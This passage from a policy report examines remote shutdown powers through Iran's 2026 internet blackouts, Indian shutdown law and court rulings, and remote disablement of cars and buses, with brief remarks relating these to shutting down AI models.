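Iran has two international gateways, according to Madory (2026), *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*. The Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences, which set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s, runs one and mainly serves universities. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) runs the other and carries the vast majority of other traffic. Iranians buy service from many providers, but according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, those providers depend on TIC for foreign connections, and the government controls all the major operators in one way or another. The ability to shut down Iran's internet is therefore concentrated in two institutions.

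The government has also built a domestic network, the National Information Network, that can keep working when the foreign connections are off. In 2012 Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson gained access to servers inside Iran and mapped the network. They found that Iranian networks were exchanging traffic using private addresses, the kind offices use for internal computers. Only people inside the country can reach a bank or government service at one of these addresses.

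The third element is access by permission. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that selected people have "white SIM cards", phone lines with unfiltered access, and that larger institutions get access at particular premises. Aceto and colleagues report that applicants in a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. In April 2026 the government unveiled "Internet Pro", which gives unfiltered access to authorized businesses and other approved customers.

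To give only approved users access to the internet, a government has to keep the country's routes up. Iran's gateway now leaves most route announcements in place, so traffic from abroad still reaches the border, where equipment discards it unless it belongs to an approved user or service. Madory contrasts this with Egypt, where withdrawing the routes left the authorities unable to choose which traffic to let through.

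These preparations make shutdowns less damaging for the government that orders them. Doug Madory and Peter Micek of Access Now argued in 2022 that embattled leaders find less damaging shutdowns more acceptable, so such shutdowns are likely to continue. They were writing about that year's nightly curfews, when Iran cut mobile internet for about 100 hours in total over two weeks of protests but left fixed lines on to limit the economic damage. Shutdowns have since become longer, which fits their argument, though Iran has also faced two wars and larger protests.

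### The blackouts of 2019, 2025 and 2026

| | November 2019 | June 2025 | January 2026 | February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Protests over fuel prices | War with Israel | Protests over the cost of living | War with the United States and Israel |
| Method | Withdrawal of many routes, blocking of other traffic | Filtering at the gateway | Discarding of nearly all traffic at the gateway | Discarding at the gateway, with more exemptions |
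| Length | 5 days to almost 2 weeks | 4 days to about 2 weeks | 10 to about 20 days | 86 to 88 days |
| Access that remained | Domestic network for most people | Approved services, some VPNs | Almost none at first | Domestic network, white SIM cards, Internet Pro |

Reported blackout lengths vary because observers choose different start and end points. For January 2026, Aceto and colleagues count up to the first signs of recovery on the 18th, while others count up to the sustained return about a week later. The last blackout began at 07:06 UTC on 28 February, when traffic fell sharply, but one set of scans shows its full effect from 1 March.

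Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, measured how Iran's shutdown method changed. In 2019, the share of the country's allocated address blocks that networks announced to the world fell from 85.1 to 54.7 per cent. In both blackouts of 2026 it stayed between 80 and 88 per cent, so monitoring routes alone would have missed them.

The change had begun by June 2025. *Iran’s Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025) traces the filtering to a centralized border gateway that inspected traffic, slowed it and let only selected types through. International traffic fell by about 90 per cent, but VPNs and similar tools still gave millions of Iranians partial access.

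On 8 January 2026 the authorities went much further. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, a newer kind of internet address that accounts for less than 1 per cent of Iran's traffic. At 16:30, or 8 p.m. in Tehran, the rest of the traffic started to fall, and by 18:45 it had almost stopped. TIC then disconnected from several foreign carriers. The domestic network, landlines and white SIM cards also failed. Project Ainita, a group that studies Iran's internet, saw this as a sign of haste, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The government had a central gateway and years of practice, but it still needed more than two hours and disabled connections it had set up for its own people.

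By the end of February, Iran had a better system of exemptions. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, compared traffic in the ten days of the January cut with a similar period of the later one. Traffic was orders of magnitude higher in the later period, though still a fraction of normal. Madory called the later cut the longest national shutdown since Libya's in 2011, which lasted nearly six months, and arguably the largest ever, since Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then.

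The shutdown cost millions of people money. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate by FactNameh, an Iranian fact-checking group, that losses were about $40 million a day, which would come to roughly $3.5 billion over 88 days. In a national survey that the president's office published, 47.5 per cent of respondents reported harm to a business or lower income, and only 8.2 per cent wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. The office had a reason to publicize these results, because it was defending its decision to reopen the internet.

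Iran's government justified both cuts of 2026 as national security measures that would keep intelligence from enemies and limit cyberattacks. Its exemptions make that hard to believe. A spokesperson said in March that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further", and Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University, pointed out that the military officials and diplomats with full access were more likely targets of cyberattacks than ordinary users. State-backed phone companies even sold unfiltered connections during the war. The cut may have stopped some attacks, but officials have published nothing that would let anyone check.

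### What still got through

Once the gateway discarded nearly all traffic, VPNs stopped working, because they need an ordinary connection to reach the server abroad. Satellite links avoid the gateway. Starlink, a satellite internet service, began accepting connections from Iran only after the 2022 protests, so Iranians could not use it in 2019. By January 2026, activists had smuggled in roughly 50,000 terminals. If 20 people had shared each one, they would have served a million of Iran's 90 million people.

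The authorities also jammed Starlink. Connections in some areas lost up to 80 per cent of their data, while other areas had little or no disruption, according to Aceto and colleagues. Owning a terminal is illegal, and a recent law treats using one as espionage, which carries the death penalty. Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026) reports that the authorities arrested four people in April 2026 for allegedly importing satellite equipment.

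An Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, reportedly said on 30 September 2026 that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collects versions of the remark from social media and interprets it mainly as an attempt to discourage buyers, since a national power cut would also stop hospitals, water pumps and the government's own offices. Terminals with batteries might stay online anyway.

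Some of the apparent leakage in 2026 was false. In one company's internet scans, the number of visible devices in Iran, meaning those that answered test messages, fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000, then rose after each reopening to more than three times the original number. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested the extra "devices", they received identical replies, even from addresses that no device can hold, because equipment at Iran's border was generating them. The University of Tehran had no visible devices on at least 12 of 14 days at the low point of the blackout, and the thousands that briefly appeared in academic networks in mid-March were almost all false replies. IPinfo, a company that sells data on internet addresses, had listed academic institutions among the networks that stayed connected, which seemed to match the categories of people with approved access.

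### Who decided to reconnect Iran

Authority over the shutdown was more divided than the technical ability to impose it, and the dispute over who held that authority became public when the government tried to end the blackout. On 12 May 2026, President Masoud Pezeshkian created a special committee on internet policy. On 25 May, 11 of its 15 members met and voted 9 to 2 to restore access, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). Traffic began to return around noon UTC on 26 May. The same day, the Administrative Court of Justice suspended the committee in response to four complaints, one from a member of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace. A judge said the case was about whether the government could create such a committee, not about public access. On state television, a legal expert argued that only the Supreme Leader could authorize a full reopening.

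Engineers went on restoring service despite the suspension. But the court had intervened on the 88th day, against the body that had voted to reconnect the country. Iran's dispute suggests that rules for a kill switch, which usually focus on who may turn something off, also need to settle who may turn it back on.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka observed the reopening from outside Iran by sending test messages twice a day from five cities to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks. The share of addresses that answered rose from about 2 to 10.5 per cent within about 18 hours. Largely the same blocks changed whichever city the messages came from, which points to a single central decision. These percentages don't measure how many people were online, because many of the tested addresses may never have had a device that would answer.

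Actual traffic recovered more slowly, reaching about 60 per cent of its level before 8 January by 29 May. Filterwatch believes the authorities deliberately kept capacity low while making the network look restored. TIC's chief executive said recovery would take several days after such a long disruption. Either explanation was plausible in the first three days, but on 5 June the conflict monitor ACLED (2026) still described connections as extremely slow, with many platforms restricted. This supports Filterwatch's explanation, because the recovery had by then taken longer than TIC's chief executive said it would.

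### Whether concentrated networks are easier to shut

In 2012, during a 52-hour internet outage in Syria, Cowie and Renesys proposed judging a country's risk of disconnection by the number of domestic companies with a direct link to a foreign provider. One or two companies meant a severe risk, fewer than ten a significant risk, and between ten and about 40 a low risk. A country with more than 40 was likely to be extremely resistant. More companies make a shutdown harder because an official can phone two in one evening, but some of 40 may refuse, delay or overlook a connection. According to Renesys, countries such as Syria license only a handful of companies with government ties, which makes disconnection easier still (SiliconANGLE, 2012).

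TechZone360 (2012) reported that Renesys put 61 countries and territories in the severe group. About 32 countries, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, were in the most resistant group, according to Cowie's article, republished by Gizmodo. When Sudan went offline in September 2013, *Sudan disconnected from the Internet* (Anderson, 2013) noted that Renesys had classified the country as vulnerable. A few such cases are weak evidence, and Cowie (2013) still presented the role of provider diversity as a hypothesis.

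Iran's 2026 blackout offers a better test, because networks with different connections faced the same government on the same days. Large mobile and hosting networks whose traffic all passed through TIC lost most of their visible devices. ArvanCloud, a company that delivers web content, remained reachable, and only about 2 per cent of observed paths to it crossed Iran's gateways. SabaIdea, an Iranian video company, had 15 address blocks, five of which were also reachable through a British content-delivery network. Those five stayed up, while the rest were subject to the shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that TIC couldn't have blocked the five without disrupting the British company's other customers. This shows that a central gateway can stop only the traffic that passes through it, but a country with more gateways wouldn't necessarily have been safe, since the government might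 have given the same order to all of them.

A hosted AI model resembles the networks behind TIC, while privately run copies of an open-weight model are more like the websites that Iran's gateway couldn't reach.

Other evidence counts against relying on the number of providers. The severe group included Andorra, Aruba and the Åland Islands, where a political shutdown seems unlikely, so the count measures whether a government could disconnect a country, not whether it would. Renesys rated China's risk of national disconnection as low, although China had cut off the province of Xinjiang for ten months in 2009 and 2010, and regional shutdowns can also do enormous harm. India, too, had many international operators, yet it imposed more shutdowns than almost any other country, most of them local. The count can also hide market concentration. LIRNEasia, a policy research organization, cited 27 operators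 licensed to carry India's international traffic, but smaller ones told the regulator that two companies held 93 per cent of the market. They were complaining about those two rivals, so the figure may be inflated.

Who owns a country's internet providers may matter more than how many there are. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) examines elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016, almost a third of which coincided with an internet shutdown. It argues that a government's ability to impose a shutdown depends on its relationship with the companies that provide access, because most direct forms of control require those companies to act. A state that owns the main provider can give the order as a shareholder, but it may have to bargain with or threaten independent or foreign owners.

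This effect is hard to separate from politics, since a government that keeps telecommunications under state ownership may also be more willing to silence its opponents. Private ownership also offers limited protection when the state issues the licences, as it does for Vodafone.

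## India and the courts: legal limits on shutdown orders

India is a good test of whether written rules restrain shutdowns. It has detailed rules and courts that hear challenges, yet for years it had more recorded shutdowns than any other country. Its phone companies carry out shutdown orders, so any restraint has to come from the law.

### From telegrams to mobile internet

The authority to order shutdowns goes back to the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885. Section 5(2), as later amended, let the central government or a state government block "any message or class of messages" during a public emergency or when needed to protect public safety. Officials also had to consider the order "necessary or expedient" for protecting India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or for preventing incitement to crime. They had to record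 their reasons in writing.

Before 2017, officials generally used a broader law, Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. It let a magistrate act in "urgent cases of nuisance or apprehended danger", and magistrates used it to order mobile internet cut off. The High Court of Gujarat upheld one such order in 2015, and the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year.

In August 2017 the government moved the decision to more senior officials. Under the Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*, only a home secretary, the civil servant who heads the central or a state home department, could normally order a shutdown. If "unavoidable circumstances" prevented this, an authorized official of at least joint secretary rank could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24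 hours. A review committee of three senior officials had to meet within five working days and record whether the order complied with the Telegraph Act. The rules did not limit how long a shutdown could last or require anyone to publish the orders.

### The Kashmir judgment of January 2020

On 4 August 2019, the day before the central government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, the authorities cut mobile, landline and internet service in the Kashmir valley. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. She could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October.

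The government had not given Bhasin's lawyers the shutdown orders they were challenging, and at first it claimed a privilege to withhold them. It eventually produced eight documents, four orders from police inspectors general and four confirmations from the region's home department. The court heard arguments in November and ruled on 10 January 2020, 159 days after the shutdown began.

In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court of India held that the constitution protects free speech and business conducted over the internet. It did not decide whether there is a right to internet access itself, because none of the lawyers had argued for one. The court ruled that officials must publish every shutdown order so that people can challenge it. Officials may not suspend service indefinitely, and they must first consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. The review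 committee must also check whether each continuing shutdown is still proportionate, within seven working days of its previous review.

The petitioners had asked the court to restore service immediately, but it did not. Instead, it told officials to review their own orders at once, revoke any that broke the law and consider allowing access to government websites, banking and hospital services. The judges said that they had not seen all the orders and could not ignore the government's warning of continuing danger. When the government offered intelligence material that it would not show the petitioners, the court presumed that the material existed and did not assess whether it was adequate.

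This caution has some justification, because judges in Delhi are poorly placed to predict violence in Kashmir. But the court did criticize the government for not trying to find out whether it could block only social media, which its lawyer had said was not feasible. The judgment came after five months without normal service, and it still left the decision with the officials who had imposed the cut.

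The ruling did little for people in Kashmir at first. On 16 January, six days later, mobile users in Kashmir's districts still could not open the approved bank and government sites that were available in some districts of neighbouring Jammu, according to the press-freedom group CPJ. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled on a second case, about the authorities' decision to limit mobile internet in the region to slow 2G. The restrictions continued for more than a year after the January ruling.

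### What the rules require now

In November 2020, the government limited each shutdown order to 15 days. The telecommunications department told a parliamentary inquiry that it had reached this figure by consensus with the "relevant stakeholders", according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021). When the committee asked who they were, the department named the law and home ministries. It had not formally consulted phone companies or the public.

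The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) replaced the 2017 rules in November 2024, under a new telecommunications act.

| | 2017 rules | Judgment of January 2020 | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order | Home secretary; in unavoidable circumstances an authorized joint secretary, with confirmation within 24 hours | No change | No change |
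| Longest order | No limit | Not indefinite | 15 days |
| Publication | Not required | Required | Required, with reasons |
| Scope | Not specified | Least intrusive measure | Defined area and type of service, if no other reasonable means would work |
| Review | Three officials, within five working days | Again within every seven working days | Three officials, within five days; they may set the order aside |

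The power to set an order aside is an improvement on the 2017 rules, which only required the committee to record its findings. But the committee still consists entirely of senior officials. For a central government order, they are the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* pointed out that the draft did not require the committee to publish its findings, and neither do the final rules.

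The time limits also leave gaps for both short and long shutdowns. A one-day shutdown can end four days before the committee has to meet. The expiry date applies to each order, not to the whole shutdown, and the 2024 rules do not stop officials from issuing a new order when the old one lapses. The judges in *Anuradha Bhasin* held that repetitive magistrates' orders under section 144 would be an abuse of power, but they set no such rule for telecom suspensions.

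### Whether officials follow the rules

The parliamentary committee took evidence in 2020 and found that nobody in the central government could tell whether the rules were working. Neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns ordered by the states, so they did not know how many orders had been issued, why, by whom, or whether a review committee had ever overturned one. Delhi had still not set up its review committee three years after the rules required one. The parliamentary committee had to cite a media count of 518 shutdowns between January 2012 and March 2021, which it could not verify.

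The ministries had not studied whether shutdowns work, either. A home ministry representative said the police judged from experience that shutdowns were worthwhile, and conceded that this was a "slightly subjective estimation". When members asked how the government could judge proportionality without such a study, the department referred them to the authorities that impose the shutdowns.

The committee concluded that officials had "grossly misused" the rules by applying them to routine policing and exam cheating, neither of which is a public emergency. It asked for a national database of orders, a definition of "public emergency" and review committees that include retired judges and members of the public. The ministries answered that policing is a matter for the states. According to Business Standard, the committee rejected this answer in a follow-up report, noting that the home ministry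 already collects national figures on riots. The 2024 rules provide for neither a database nor outside reviewers.

Jammu and Kashmir told the inquiry that it had issued 93 orders since the January 2020 judgment and had published them all on a government website. Of these, 76 confirmed directions that lower-ranking authorized officers had already given, so the procedure for "unavoidable circumstances" had apparently become the normal one. Under the same national rules, Kerala reported no shutdowns since 2017, and Bihar reported three in two years, none longer than five days. Differences this large suggest that local conditions and the attitudes of state officials affect the use of shutdowns more than the text of the rules does.

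Outside Jammu and Kashmir, many governments did not publish their orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, examined India's 28 states over the three years after the judgment. Eighteen had shut down the internet at least once, and 11 of those had not published their orders as the court required. This is the clearest evidence of non-compliance, because the duty to publish is simple and outsiders can check whether a state has met it. Failing to publish also undermines the other safeguards, since people can't easily challenge an order they can't find.

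The number of shutdowns is harder to interpret. The totals for India below are those Access Now originally published in its annual reports, except for the 2025 figure, which comes from its latest report.

| Year | Shutdowns in India | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | First full year of the 2017 rules |
| 2019 | 121 | |
| 2020 | 109 | Judgment in January, 15-day limit in November |
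| 2021 | 106 | |
| 2022 | 84 | |
| 2023 | 116 | |
| 2024 | 84 | New rules in November |
| 2025 | 65 | First full year of the 2024 rules |

It is unclear from the yearly totals whether the court and the new rules reduced shutdowns. The 2025 total is about half the 2018 total, which is consistent with some effect. But 2018, the first full year of the 2017 rules, had the highest total, and 2023 was almost as bad as 2019. Protests, elections and communal violence also vary from year to year, and there is no comparable country without the reforms to measure India against. The reforms could even have raised the count, because publication makes shutdowns easier to find and a 15-day limit can turn one long shutdown into several separate decisions. Comparing the total hours of disconnection and the number of people affected before and after each reform would be a better test, but that is difficult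 without a national database.

### Two shutdowns in Delhi in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a movement called the Cockroach Janta Party occupied Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. The movement demanded the education minister's resignation over leaked papers for NEET, the national medical entrance exam. Between 17 and 23 July, the home ministry issued six orders suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. On 20 July, the Internet Freedom Foundation complained that no order had been made public, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026).

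The Software Freedom Law Centre, a legal services organization, asked the Delhi High Court to quash the six orders. It argued that the orders identified no public emergency and that officials had not considered milder measures. It also asked the court to make the government publish its suspension orders, according to Thapliyal's *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar* (2026). On 25 July the minister resigned, the protest ended and service soon returned. The group withdrew its case two days later, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026), and no court decided whether six orders in seven days were lawful.

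The government imposed another, larger shutdown in October, when the movement called a protest about the electoral rolls. It cut mobile internet for 24 hours from 10 p.m. on 9 October within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of the central government. The shutdown covered about 50 square kilometres, seven times the area of the one in July, but Wi-Fi and broadband stayed on. In a dispute over transport restrictions, the Supreme Court had ordered the government on 9 October to lift complete bans on certain services. On 11 October the court found a prima facie case of contempt, mainly because metro stations had closed on the day of the protest (Roy, *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests*). A separate petition asked the court to examine the internet shutdown itself (Thapliyal, 2026, *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet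 Shutdown*).

The court sent one of the contempt notices to Union Home Secretary Govind Mohan, the official the 2024 rules authorize to order central government shutdowns. Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026) reports that Mohan apologized unconditionally but denied deliberately disobeying the court. Mohan told the court that the police had asked for a one-day suspension and that officials had considered it proportionate given their experience of the July protest. IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) adds that the government asked the court to change its order to allow further internet suspensions when necessary, subject to the legal safeguards.

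The October shutdown was far narrower than the one in Kashmir in 2019. It affected a single type of service in a defined area and had a fixed end, and the 2024 rules require all three limits. The rules may therefore narrow shutdowns even if they rarely prevent one. Another possible explanation is that a central government has strong reasons to keep its own capital connected. The two Delhi cases also show that a short shutdown is hard to challenge, because the petitioners in July had about a week and anyone who objected in October had a day.

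Officials can also block online information under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which the suspension rules don't cover. In *Anuradha Bhasin* the Supreme Court described this as a power over particular websites, which the government may not use to restrict the internet generally. On 19 June 2026 the Delhi High Court dismissed a challenge to a block on the whole of the messaging service Telegram, in a case connected with the repeat of the NEET exam. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, considers the result defensible on the statute's wording but objects that the court supplied no limiting principle. Such a block can disrupt people who rely on one app for work and family almost as much as a suspension of mobile data.

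### The three-part test

Mohan calls the October shutdown proportionate, a term from human rights law. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), sets out the three-part test for restrictions on free expression under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The government has to show that its restriction meets all three parts.

1. The restriction must have a basis in law. The law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it allows. A statute that mentions public order or national security without describing the circumstances that justify a shutdown is probably too vague.
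2. It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order. Protecting a government from criticism is not such an aim.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. Officials must choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit.

OHCHR concludes that blanket shutdowns can never be justified, because they disrupt many legitimate activities and prevent people from calling for help. Blocking a particular communications service may be justified in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort.

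India's rules meet part of this standard. They are public, name the responsible officials, and require reasons and a search for alternatives. They are weaker on precision, since the parliamentary committee found no clear definition of a public emergency. The third part of the standard is the hardest to apply in practice because it requires evidence that shutdowns work, and the ministries told Parliament they had not gathered any.

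OHCHR recommends safeguards that India's rules lack. It says a court or another independent body should approve a shutdown beforehand, and officials should announce it in advance and explain its legal basis, scope and duration. There is time for prior approval before exams and announced protests, but sudden violence can start before a judge can hold a hearing. In such emergencies, a judge could confirm the order afterward. India's rules already cancel a junior official's order unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours, and a judge could take over that role.

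### Court rulings in other countries

A court can restore service only if it rules while the shutdown is still in force. The High Court of Zimbabwe did so on 21 January 2019, about a week after the government cut internet access during protests over fuel prices. It ordered the government and the phone companies to restore service, and they did. The court held that the security minister who had ordered the shutdown had no legal power to do so. The judge could decide this quickly because determining who had that power required no secret intelligence or prediction of violence. But such a ruling doesn't prevent the right official from giving the same order later. In February 2022 NetBlocks, a monitoring group, reported slowed connections in Zimbabwe during an opposition rally.

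Togo's government cut internet access for three days in September 2017. Almost three years later, on 25 June 2020, the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ruled that the government had violated freedom of expression and ordered it to pay compensation. The ruling gave the petitioners some redress and set a precedent for the region, but it came too late to help anyone who had needed the internet during the shutdown. It also didn't end the practice, as NetBlocks reported restrictions on several platforms in Togo during protests in June 2025.

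The same regional court acted much faster after Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021. Within weeks it issued an interim order that left the ban in place but, while the case continued, barred the authorities from prosecuting or harassing people who used the service. Such orders can reduce the harm from a shutdown while judges decide whether it is lawful.

Higher courts have sometimes overturned rulings against shutdowns. In February 2018, the Islamabad High Court ruled that suspending mobile service was illegal, but Pakistan's Supreme Court reversed the decision in April 2020. In Indonesia, a Jakarta court ruled against a shutdown in June 2020, but according to OHCHR the Constitutional Court overturned that ruling in October 2021.

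It is hard to tell from these cases how much the rulings deterred governments. Shutdowns later recurred in Zimbabwe, Togo and Pakistan, but officials might have ordered more of them without the litigation, and shutdowns that governments abandon on legal advice leave no public record. The effect of timing is clearer. OHCHR notes that cases can take years and that some judges dismiss them as moot once service returns, so it recommends that courts be able to declare a shutdown unlawful even after it has ended. In Zambia, a challenge to the telecommunications regulator led to a March 2022 court order, agreed between the parties, that restricted future shutdowns.

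## Cars and buses: disablement by lenders, makers and intruders

India's rules require a senior civil servant to sign an internet shutdown order. An American car lender can disable a borrower's car without asking any official, because the borrower agreed to this in the loan contract. The lender does this by remote disablement, which means sending a signal over a network to make a device in someone else's possession unusable.

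### How lenders disable cars

A starter-interrupt device lets a lender stop a car from starting by sending a command over the internet if the borrower misses a payment. Cluley's *Remote hacker immobilises over 100 cars* describes the device as a box about the size of a deck of cards, which a dealer mounts under the dashboard and connects to the ignition system. Some devices can also sound the horn as a payment reminder, and some contain a GPS tracker to help the lender find the car.

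Torque News describes a version in which the borrower receives a code after each monthly payment and has to enter it to keep the car working. A delay in the lender's office could therefore strand someone who has paid, whereas a car that stops only when the lender sends a command keeps working if the lender does nothing.

Lenders fit these devices mainly for subprime borrowers, whose credit records suggest a high risk of default. The New York Times reported in 2014 that about two million American vehicles had one.

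Lenders argue that the device makes these loans possible. ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack* reports that Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to people who would not otherwise have qualified for credit, in exchange for permission to install one. A car is poor security for a loan if the borrower can drive it away, because the lender has to pay someone to find and tow it, and then sell it, often for less than the debt. Disabling the car costs almost nothing and may get the borrower to pay the next morning. Some borrowers would also rather lose the use of a car for a day than lose the car. But this doesn't show that lenders pass on their savings through lower interest rates, and a buyer with no other offer of credit can't bargain much over the terms.

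The low cost also makes it easier for lenders to act early. Few would send a tow truck for a payment that is one day late, but Torque News, citing the Times, reports that a device can disable a car after a single day. The Times described a mother in Las Vegas whose car would not start when she needed to take her feverish daughter to hospital. She was three days behind on her payments. Other borrowers said that lenders had left them stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods, or that their cars had shut down at traffic lights or, in one case, on a freeway. A device that only blocks the starter shouldn't stop a running engine, so the shutdowns in traffic were probably caused by bad wiring, a different kind of device or an unrelated fault. A starter-blocking device can still prevent a car that has stalled at a junction from restarting.

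A lender with a GPS tracker can see where a car is, but not why the borrower needs it that day. Even a careful lender can therefore cause serious harm by remotely disabling the car if the borrower cannot quickly override the shutoff.

### What the law requires of lenders

American lenders can usually repossess a car without going to court after the borrower defaults. The commercial code that the states have adopted allows this as long as the lender avoids a "breach of the peace", which rules out force and threats. That limit suits repossession in person. It offers little protection when a lender disables the car remotely, and some states have added specific rules for that.

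California's rules apply to dealers that lend to their own customers. The dealer must tell the buyer in writing, at the time of sale, that the car has a starter-interrupt device. The dealer must warn the buyer ten days before disabling the car, or five days before if payments are weekly, and again at least 48 hours before. In an emergency, the buyer must be able to start the disabled car for at least 24 hours.

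These safeguards work before the harm occurs, whereas an Indian review committee may not meet until a short shutdown is over. A borrower who is warned has time to pay or to show that the dealer made a mistake. But no judge or regulator has to approve disabling the car, so the dealer, who wants the money, still decides whether the borrower is in default.

Federal regulators have relied on a general ban on unfair practices in consumer finance. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. The privacy organization EPIC (2017) asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to stop lenders from using the devices to track borrowers and disable their cars. According to Belles's *Under the Hood*, CFPB examiners later faulted lenders for "unfairly engaging devices that interfered with driving" and concluded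 that the harm outweighed the benefit.

The bureau also sued USASF, a loan servicer, according to The American Prospect. The suit alleged that since 2016 the company had illegally disabled cars, failed to provide refunds and "misapplied" payments, which cost borrowers more than $1 million in additional interest. Misapplied payments are especially dangerous when a lender can disable cars, because an accounting error can make a borrower who has paid look late.

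Such enforcement depends on how active the bureau is. Consumer Federation of America (2025) listed improper use of starter-interrupt devices among the illegal practices CFPB examiners had found, and warned that these practices could continue unchecked if the bureau dismantled much of its supervision of car lending. State rules would still apply, but borrowers in states without them would have to rely on their contracts and general repossession law.

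### The Texas Auto Center case

In February 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center began to complain that their cars would not start or that their horns were going off in the middle of the night. The manager at first blamed mechanical failure. At one point up to a hundred customers were complaining, and some could silence the horn only by removing the battery. Police said people had missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010).

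The dealership controlled its devices through a website called Webtech Plus. A 20-year-old debt collector who had lost his job there allegedly logged in and disabled more than 100 cars. ITBusiness.ca reports that the intruder also deleted customer accounts and transferred some leases to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. The trouble stopped only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). The Austin police's high-tech crime unit then traced the access to the former employee, arrested him on 17 March and charged him with felony breach of computer security.

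The dealership took the standard precaution of closing the man's account when he left, but a colleague's password still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*. The database described in the article covered 1,100 customers, so the intruder disabled roughly one car for every eleven customers.

Several ordinary controls would have made this much harder. If the website had required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, the password alone would not have been enough to log in. The system could have checked each command against the payment records and rejected any that targeted customers who were up to date. Since a dealership with 1,100 customers rarely has a good reason to disable 100 cars at once, the system could also have limited how many cars one employee could disable in an hour, or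 required a second employee to approve a large batch.

An automatic alert could have revealed the attack quickly. The dealership instead learned of it from customers, and then blamed the cars. Police traced the intruder, so the logins must have been recorded, but apparently nobody was checking the records.

The damage was limited because the cars belonged to one dealership's customers and a password reset ended the attack. Someone with the same access to every car from a large manufacturer could strand far more people. A central channel for shutting down AI models would be a similarly attractive target.

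### Slowing a stolen car for the police

General Motors has offered remote slowing of stolen cars since its 2009 models through OnStar, a service that connects cars to a call centre. The owner first reports the theft to the police. OnStar then locates the car by GPS, and officers must confirm that they can see it and that road conditions are safe before an OnStar operator sends a signal that reduces engine power. The car slows gradually, and the driver can still steer and brake. OnStar can also block the ignition so that a thief who has parked can't restart the engine.

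In October 2009, OnStar slowed a Chevrolet Tahoe that an armed man had stolen in Visalia, California, and the police chase ended within minutes. This shows that the system can work, but not how often it prevents a crash. It is easy to check whether the system achieved its aim, which is for the police to recover the car safely.

Under this arrangement, the owner reports the theft, the police check the circumstances on the road, and the company sends the signal. A false report or a mistaken officer could still cause harm, but each party has a chance to notice another's error. With a starter-interrupt device, by contrast, the lender decides that the borrower is late, sends the command and benefits from the payment. Slowing the car is also safer than stopping it suddenly, because a car that loses all power at high speed could kill the driver or someone else.

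### The Oslo bus tests

A manufacturer may be able to disable a vehicle even if nobody designed a switch for that purpose. In August 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. In a project that Bus-News calls "Lion Cage", Ruter drove both buses into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals.

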